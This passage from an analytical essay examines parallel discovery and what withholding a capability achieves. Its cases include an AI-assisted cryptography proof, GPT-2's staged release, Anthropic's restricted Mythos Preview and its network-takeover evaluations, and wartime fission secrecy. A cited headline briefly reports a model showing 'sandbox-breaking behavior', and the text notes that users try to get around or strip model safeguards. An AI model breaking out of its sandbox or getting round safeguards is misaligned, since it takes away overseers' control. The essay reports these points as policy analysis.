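The proof is difficult because Bob and Charlie can each do well separately. If the attacker tosses a coin and sends the whole ciphertext to one of them, each is right three quarters of the time, but both are right only half the time because they are never wrong at the same time. Both proofs therefore show that if Bob and Charlie each do unusually well, they must also disagree often. Ragavan calls the rival construction and proof "essentially identical" to his own. The main difference is in one lemma, for which he uses the pattern of which Pauli strings commute (give the same result in either order), while Ananth and Sahai use the strings' orthogonality.

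The two teams' methods differed more than their results. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question at a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years before. This time he had the AI system, which by default coordinates four agents in parallel, work in two-hour stretches, and he checked and redirected it after each one. Its early attempts could only limit the attackers' probability of success to fixed values above one half. He pushed it towards simpler techniques, and in the sixth round it found a complete proof. Ananth and Sahai instead used a system built at UCLA that helps AI models propose solutions and criticise them.

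The teams learned of the overlap by luck, when Ragavan sent his proof to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin, who heard about the other proof in a meeting with his adviser, Ananth. Lin put the teams in touch, and they merged their papers. Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026) give both versions of the lemma in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* and have released a computer-checked version of the security proof. They report that the AI found the approach and the proof but did not choose the question.

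The two teams made the discovery in parallel, but they shared a question, an AI model and the literature. Earlier in 2026, Broadbent and several collaborators had published a very similar scheme with a smaller set of keys and conjectured a weaker form of security for it. Ananth remembered having seen the scheme just before he was due to post the paper. Broadbent told Scientific American that it felt as if her field had handed the AI the answer "on a silver platter".

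A third team was also close. Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi had been studying the same broad family of schemes since May, with some help from older OpenAI and Google models. In *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (2026), they obtained partial security results for the exact set of keys that Ragavan used. They also noticed that Ananth and Sahai's original set was only about half as large, so their paper and Ragavan's were not quite identical. Within the same month, Broadbent's group extended the result to longer messages in *Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages* (2026).

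Someone would probably have solved the problem fairly soon even without GPT-5.6. The talk and the new model are probably why two complete proofs arrived on the same day.

### Correlated discovery

Discoveries that share a cause are correlated. The Poisson model leaves this effect out, and it can be large.

Suppose that eleven groups give the same problem to an AI model and that each has a 10% chance of solving it. If the chances are independent, a group that succeeds should put the probability that at least one of the other ten also succeeds at

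$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Now suppose instead that there is a one-in-five chance that the AI model is capable of finding the proof at all and that, if it is, each group has an even chance of getting the proof out of it. Each group's overall chance is still $0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$. But a group that succeeds now knows that the AI model is capable, so the probability that another group succeeds too is

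$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%.$$

Sharing a model also makes it more likely that none of the eleven groups solves the problem. In this example, the chance of that is 80%, compared with 31% if the groups are independent. Discoveries would then come in bursts after the release of a more capable model, with long gaps between bursts. A historical average over both the bursts and the gaps would badly understate the chance that another group has just found the same thing.

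Ananth seems to have reasoned this way. He told Scientific American that he had been preparing himself for a rival, since if ChatGPT could solve the problem, "everybody has access to it". The same logic applies to a laboratory that finds something dangerous with a publicly available model. If only its own staff can run the model, the laboratory has more reason to think no one else has found the same thing, at least until a competitor has an equally good model.

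One pair of proofs can't show how strong the effect is. The story became news because the proofs coincided, and nobody has reported how many other people gave the model the same problem and failed. There is also some evidence that AI systems do not simply converge on what human researchers are about to find. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals were fairly close to human work in the problems they chose but tended to differ in the specific mechanism for solving them. However, the paper compared AI with people, not two groups using the same AI, so such groups might still get the same answer. It also concerns open-ended proposals, whereas the cryptographers had given their model a precise theorem to prove.

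### Other common causes

AI groups had much in common before they began using AI to do research. Epoch AI suggests that knowledge might spread from rich laboratories to poorer ones when researchers gossip, change jobs, or reconstruct a rival's innovation from public information. Job moves can be especially important because employees take unpublished knowledge with them, including which approaches failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose model eventually overtook GPT-4.

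Epoch also mentions "four minute mile" effects, a kind of feasibility signal. Runners had tried for years to run a mile in under four minutes before Roger Bannister did it in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. The 2024 announcement of o1 probably had a similar effect on other laboratories, though it is unclear how much later the reasoning models that followed would have arrived without it.

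Distillation can let one group match another's capability without discovering it independently. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others catch up by identifying and reverse-engineering its key advances. It says distillation speeds this up. Shayne Longpre of MIT told Fast Company Middle East that preventing distillation entirely may be impossible. But distillation requires access to the original model's answers, so a company can make it harder by restricting who may use the model.

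Shared hardware can also lead companies to reach the same capability at about the same time. Several companies buy the same kinds of chips, and when a new generation arrives, a training run that was too expensive for any of them may become affordable for all of them in the same year. Their results would then arrive close together even if they never read each other's papers. It is unclear how much of this timing comes from hardware, because the companies that can afford the chips also hire from the same pool of researchers, which could have the same effect.

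### Capabilities that stayed with one group

Some capabilities have taken much longer to spread. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier presented case studies of nine models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3. Cottier found that DeepMind was the first other group to produce a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication in May 2020. Meta released the first equally good open model, OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3's publication, and this was also the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3.

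This was slow even though OpenAI had published a long paper about GPT-3. Cottier found that most groups that obtained a similar model before OPT-175B did so through their own incremental research. Cost was also a serious obstacle. Epoch estimates that Meta used about 40% more computation to train OPT-175B than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Gaps between countries have also persisted. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps of four to 14 months. Chinese researchers could read the same papers and use many of the same American models throughout, so shared public knowledge evidently doesn't bring all groups to the same capability at the same time.

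GPT-4's 352 days at the top are the best evidence that a single company can stay well ahead. OpenAI was probably the only company with the capability for longer than the public dates suggest, because it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. But a lead can also look longer than it is when a rival delays publication. DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020 but didn't describe it publicly until December 2021, so for a year outsiders could not see that Gopher had already overtaken GPT-3.

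## How much time does withholding an AI capability buy?

In two well-documented cases, withholding an AI capability gained between three weeks and six months, depending on what counts as a match. OpenAI kept back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, and two students released a copy of it in August. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. About three weeks later, an OpenAI model came close to Mythos's score on a difficult test, although Anthropic's partners were already using a stronger version of Mythos than the one tested.

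### A model of lead time

Suppose that $n$ rivals are working towards a withheld capability, that each needs $m$ months on average, and that they arrive independently at constant rates. The rates add up, as in Commey's model, so the expected lead is $m/n$ months. If defenders need $T$ months to prepare, the chance that at least one rival arrives before they finish is

$$P = 1 - e^{-nT/m}.$$

With three rivals who each need 12 months on average, the expected lead is 4 months. If defenders need 3 months, there is still a 53% chance that a rival arrives before they are ready. A few very long leads pull the average up, and half of all leads last less than 2.8 months. For a 90% chance of a lead of at least 3 months, the expected lead would have to be about 28 months.

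If a feasibility signal doubles the rivals' speed, each needs only 6 months. The expected lead falls to 2 months, and the chance of an early arrival rises to 78%.

Correlation between rivals' arrival times can lengthen or shorten the lead. If the three rivals are all waiting for the same new chip and would arrive together, they shorten the lead no more than one rival would. The expected lead is then 12 months, and the chance that they arrive within 3 months is 22%.

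The lead tends to be shorter when the laboratory succeeded for a reason that also helps its rivals. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, so that each rival needs 4 months on average, or hard, so that each needs 20. The overall average is still 12 months and the expected lead is still 4, but the chance that a rival succeeds within 3 months is now 63%. The laboratory's success is also evidence that the problem is easy. If that success was five times as likely on an easy problem as on a hard one, the expected lead drops to 2.2 months and the chance that a rival succeeds within 3 months rises to 81%.

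The constant rates are the least realistic part of the model. Training a large AI system takes months, so a rival that develops the capability within weeks of hearing the news must have started earlier.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, and released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million on August 20. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

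Others had built large versions by then. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had made his own 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. His reasons had little to do with GPT-2 itself: somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, he argued, and researchers needed accepted habits of caution before that happened. (His model also fell short of the original's performance.)

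Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two Brown University students, released their copy of GPT-2 on August 22, 189 days after OpenAI announced the model and 75 days before it released the full version. In the same week, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI therefore had the capability to itself for less time than it took another group to publish a copy. The capability stayed unpublished for that long partly because other groups also withheld their copies.

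Critics disagreed about what was wrong with delaying GPT-2's release. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that several months was too long, since software researchers often wait only about one month before disclosing a flaw. The comparison is poor because no patch stops people from believing fake text. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When he later published his own team's model, he accepted that they were dangerous and gave this as a reason for openness. Zachary Lipton, whom Whittlestone and Ovadya cite, suggested that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a way to create hype.

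Whittlestone and Ovadya also describe a defence of delay that doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. If much more harmful systems are coming soon, researchers may benefit from practising restraint on harmless ones. This is close to Leahy's argument, and replication doesn't refute it.

OpenAI reported in 2019 that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible, and that people found GPT-2's writing convincing. It also reported that its best detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which it considered too low for a detector used alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, as would be expected if the delay had worked or if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

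### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave defenders access. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

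Anthropic disclosed that the capability existed and published test scores, but it did not release the model to the public. It published technical details of some flaws that already had patches. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal a document's contents but lets Anthropic prove later what it had found by the time it published the hash.

When Mythos launched, Anthropic estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The article appeared four weeks after the launch, and its title casts doubt on the estimate.

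### When a rival matched it

The doubts came from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In one test, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

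On April 30, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, raises this to 3 of 10, the same as Mythos Preview's April score. But by then AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower".

| Model | When AISI reported | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
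|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to show whether one model is better than another on the first network. If two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 6 successes against 3 about 37% of the time. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether these models could break into a well-defended system.

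Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks and finds a clearer difference. The newer version of Mythos, which Anthropic's partners received in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). This puts the two models about four months of ordinary progress apart, though the intervals overlap. Epoch adds that some early comparisons hid this gap because they used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

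Anthropic's lead therefore depended on the threat. GPT-5.5 could also take over a small, poorly defended network, so the lead there was about three weeks. Epoch finds Mythos Preview much better at turning known flaws into working attacks, and for that threat the lead was probably several months.

OpenAI's arrival didn't end the protection, because OpenAI restricted its model too. Axios reports that OpenAI put strict limits on the public version and gave vetted defenders a less limited one. The lead-time model, in which the lead ends when the first rival arrives, is too pessimistic when that rival also withholds.

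### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models are harder to restrict, since users can remove the safeguards. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

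The estimate comes from matching each open model with the closed model that performed most like it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short security tasks, a gap of four months. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse on the networks. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few networks.

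The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt on one of the networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either version of Opus. An attacker who waits for an open model therefore pays less and faces fewer restrictions.

Adding four to seven months to April 7 suggests an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of forecast because the open models it tested had caught up only with models from before the large jumps of April. A later test supports this caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

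### From withholding the model to withholding the skill

Anthropic widened access before any open model caught up. On June 2 it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release. One week later, after the public had waited 63 days, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026).

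The US government also influenced the timing. Axios reported that the White House urged Anthropic in the spring not to broaden access to Mythos. After the June release, the government used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and its restricted version, Mythos 5. It later allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

By November, Anthropic was selling one underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations, while Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says that when Fable blocks a security request, an older model answers instead. In early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer security blocks than the previous Fable, and Anthropic says the safeguards are no weaker.

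OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It began releasing Astra two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. That month, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

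Withholding only the dangerous skill lets everyone else use the model, which makes a long restriction easier to sustain. But this approach depends on safeguards that millions of people can try to get around, whereas an attacker without access to Mythos Preview had nothing to probe. It also gives a company little exclusivity if its rival has the same skill behind similar safeguards. On a test of simulated attacks, Anthropic lists 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. These scores are only weak evidence that the companies were level, because the two models were scored on different tasks.

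### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. By May 22, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual.

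These organisations were repairing their own products. Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, fared worse. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that it was probably undercounting the patches, but it accepted that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

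More time helped only somewhat. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the company's May 22 totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, across all severities. By November 2, Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 reported and 629 patched. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

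Someone usually has to check a flaw before Anthropic can report it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings in September, of which only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Garrity, who works for a security company, also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws but the ledger listed 202.

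He found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is a small sign of parallel discovery. It also shows that the discoverer's queue of unreported flaws uses up lead time, because maintainers get no warning about a flaw while it waits months for review.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) is more sceptical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release details. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch leaves that question open. Recorded serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations may have spent more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer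 saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools.

If Schneier is right, the restriction achieved less than Anthropic claimed, because attackers could already use commercially available models to look for many of the same flaws. It would still have kept attackers from using a model that was unusually good at exploiting flaws.

Firefox is the best evidence that a head start can do lasting good. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that each round of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs. But Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results, so scanning with the earlier model had not found all the bugs before the next one was available.

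### Did the announcements hurry rivals?

GPT-2's announcement clearly encouraged people to copy it, since Gokaslan and Cohen set out to rebuild a model that OpenAI had publicly withheld.

Mythos Preview's announcement can't have prompted the development of GPT-5.5, which was ready for testing within weeks, or DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out at about the same time. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from its general strength in coding and reasoning. Rivals were already pursuing that strength for commercial reasons, so the announcement gave them little technical direction. It may have led them to spend more on security skills afterwards, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

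Others might have suspected that the capability existed even if Anthropic had said nothing. In 2026 a rumour alone prompted OpenAI to start work on the Navier–Stokes equations, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred from the silence of American physicists that their country had a secret project. Anthropic could hardly have kept the model secret anyway, because it needed staff at about 50 organisations to use it.

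The announcement also prompted defenders to act sooner. Anthropic says it led many organisations outside the programme to scan their own code with models already on the market. In the lead-time model, an announcement that halves the lead is still worth making if it cuts defenders' preparation time by more than half. For example, if the expected lead falls from 4 months to 2 but preparation time falls from 3 months to 1, the chance that a rival gets the capability before defenders are ready drops from 53% to 39%.

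## What did withholding fission research achieve from 1939 to 1945?

Physicists kept several important results on nuclear fission out of print during the Second World War, and they found a way to protect the authors' credit. But they started too late to stop other governments from taking an interest, and it is doubtful that their secrecy slowed Germany much. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, partly because spies got around it and partly because the lack of new papers was a clue that the research had become secret.

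### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany, with Lise Meitner in Sweden and Otto Frisch in Denmark, discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Nobody yet knew whether each split released more than one new neutron on average. If it did, the splits might multiply in a chain reaction, which could produce power and perhaps an explosion.

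Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!"

On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a fission team in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, suggested that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

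By then the Columbia physicists had independently made the same discovery. Both teams believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but according to Weart nobody else was doing a similar experiment. Their mistake made withholding seem more futile than it was.

The number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. After German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on March 15, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to delay the Columbia papers, and he reluctantly agreed. On March 31, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay publishing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

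Prominent British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it despite doubting that anyone could keep important results from military experts. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also promised to cooperate. In early April, Joliot cabled back: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now."

The French refused to withhold their results partly because Joliot believed in open science. His team also feared that if rivals published first, it could lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, and it doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group, and Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr.

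The French also thought the secret was already out. An American news release had wrongly implied that the Carnegie group had made the discovery first. That group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945) attributes the French refusal to one letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Either way, the incomplete agreement gave the French an argument against joining it.

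The French group's refusal was enough to defeat the attempt at secrecy because any group that knew the result could publish it. This is a general problem with voluntary secrecy. Even if each of ten laboratories is 95% likely to keep an agreement, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. The refusal also gave the other groups less reason to withhold their work. If Columbia had stayed silent, Germany would have read the French results anyway and Columbia would have lost priority.

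Szilard countered that if the Americans kept withholding their results, they would know Joliot's while he wouldn't know theirs, so he would eventually have to join them. This might have worked over a year or two, but what the French had already published would have remained public. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to settle the matter at Columbia, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers came out too.

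The French paper of April 22 estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth independently wrote to the War Office. Weart credits the French results with prompting official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

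It is unclear how much an agreement to withhold research would have delayed progress, since the discovery of fission was already public. Once interested, researchers in different countries made similar progress without one another's papers. Between June 1939 and February 1940, according to Weart, American, French, German and Soviet researchers all concluded that they could build a nuclear reactor if they found a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. None of them published this conclusion.

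### Breit's committee and the dated papers

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard asked a government committee to organise secrecy and suggested extra pay for young physicists to make up for the publications they would lose. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

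Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactors in February and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his thesis. Anderson and Fermi had also found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbed very few neutrons, which made it a promising moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but agreed after Pegram made the same request.

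In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner delayed publication at Szilard's urging. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium and so completed the first step of the process Turner had described. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

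McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with the fission problem. Turner's paper would have shown them the connection, but Szilard had just persuaded him to withhold it. Authors can't be relied on to withhold a dangerous result if secrecy also keeps them from learning why it is dangerous.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a better system. He had proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council that spring, and he became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. Smyth and Weart describe a simple procedure:

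1. When a journal editor doubted whether to print a paper, he sent it to Breit, either directly or through the main committee's chairman.
2. Breit usually circulated it to the subcommittee, whose members included Pegram and the physicist Eugene Wigner.
3. Breit told the editor what they had decided. Harmless papers could appear, while sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers.
4. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

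Smyth calls the voluntary scheme "very successful in preventing publication". He adds that most American physicists soon moved to war work, which reduced the number of papers almost to nothing, so the committee had few papers left to withhold.

Breit's procedure still worked far better than Szilard's plan of 1939. The fall of France had changed opinion, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed only one country's journals to agree, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*.

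The discovery of plutonium shows how the scheme protected credit. A 2021 review in *Inference* of Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* dates the discovery to December 1940, at the University of California. The team sent its two papers to the *Physical Review* in January and March 1941, and the journal printed them in April 1946. Glenn Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

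Releasing the papers still took some care after the war. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces letters from that spring in which Tate listed 18 withheld items and said their authors had agreed to publication. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, thought further delay would harm research but wanted Tate to check first because of public alarm about spies. Richard Tolman, who had led the committee on declassification, guessed that a few items might still need to stay secret. Tate went ahead with many of the papers because he judged that they contained nothing the government had not already indicated.

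Nobody else seems to have published the plutonium discovery in the meantime, so nobody needed the dated papers to settle a dispute over who made it first. The delay also mattered less to established scientists than to someone like Anderson, who could hardly show a future employer a secret thesis.

Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that this voluntary screening gradually grew into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The people who created the secrecy expected it to be temporary, and even the military planners expected to lift most of it soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

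### Did secrecy about graphite mislead Germany?

The strongest claim for wartime secrecy concerns Fermi's graphite measurement. Physicists express how readily a material absorbs neutrons as a cross section, here in millibarns, and a good moderator needs a low one. These are the main estimates for pure carbon:

| Estimate | Cross section (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction, Germany, 1939 | 3.0 |
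| Anderson and Fermi's measurement, New York, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen's measurement, Germany, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| Measurement in Chicago, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |

A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could work only if the figure was below 7.8. Bothe's result was uncertain by about 1 either way, and he concluded that carbon was hardly usable. Germany concentrated on heavy water, a much scarcer moderator, and never obtained enough of it. Weart argues that publishing the American figure of 3.0 might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Bothe would have seen it months before his own experiment. Since Heisenberg had also predicted 3.0, Bothe would have had good reason to suspect that his graphite was impure.

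This story has serious problems. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Bothe was right about the graphite Germany could get. By the paper's corrected figures, that graphite contained the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 for the American graphites. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, detected the boron within months. In its February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged that Bothe's sample had been impure but considered it practically impossible to make purer carbon.

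The Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its American imports of petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for making steel. Park and colleagues also think that Fermi reached his figure of 3.0 largely through errors in his experiment. The result did not settle the matter for him and Szilard, who kept considering other moderators until they had the purer material.

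The popular account comes largely from Heisenberg, who after the war blamed Bothe's experiment. Park and colleagues note that the historian Mark Walker had already warned against accepting Heisenberg's claims uncritically. Gottstein offers a broader explanation, that Germany gave up on a bomb because the work had shown that building one would be extremely expensive, slow and useless for winning the war.

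Given these objections, Fermi's figure alone probably wouldn't have enabled Germany to build a reactor. It could still have encouraged the Germans to look harder for purer graphite. The army called this practically impossible, but it didn't know how promising the American results were. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. That might have corrected Bothe's measurement, but a reactor needed hundreds of tons. Secrecy may therefore have denied Germany an option that it probably couldn't have used.

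American and German research was very similar despite the secrecy. In January 1941, within two weeks of each other, Fermi and Bothe burned graphite and measured how many neutrons the ash absorbed. Both found less than half the absorption they expected, and Szilard and Hanle separately suggested that boron had escaped during burning. German physicists could repeat Fermi's experiments without reading his papers, but they had no easy substitute for the American oil industry.

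Secrecy may also have misled allies. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed their lead. Weart thinks the withheld figure could have led them to a different approach too.

### What Flerov inferred, and what spies supplied

Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. He and Konstantin Petrzhak reported this in the *Physical Review* in 1940, in a paper that Ptak describes as directly interesting to hundreds of nuclear physicists. Two years later, while serving in the Red Army, Flerov looked through some recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin to recommend resuming research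 and building an atomic bomb.

The lack of published fission research was easy to notice. A wartime item in TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice. But physicists also had less open research of any kind to publish, which gave Flerov an innocent explanation for the missing fission papers.

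Suppose he at first thought there was a 30% chance of an American bomb project, and was certain that such a project would stop fission papers from appearing. If there was a 50% chance that the papers would have stopped without a project, their absence should raise his estimate only to 46%. If that chance was 10%, his estimate should rise to 81%. Censors can therefore weaken the clue by continuing to allow harmless papers on the same subject. Breit's committee let such papers through, but there were soon very few to publish.

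Flerov's inference was correct, but it's hard to say how much difference his letter made. According to the Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, Stalin started a small nuclear weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by both his scientists and intelligence reports. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, was still pleading for more support in September 1944.

Screening journals could not stop people who already had access to the secrets from leaking them. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project included the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes the first Soviet atomic bomb as a "Sovietized" copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. That gap shows how long it took to build a bomb with stolen information,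 so it is poor evidence of how long independent discovery would have taken.

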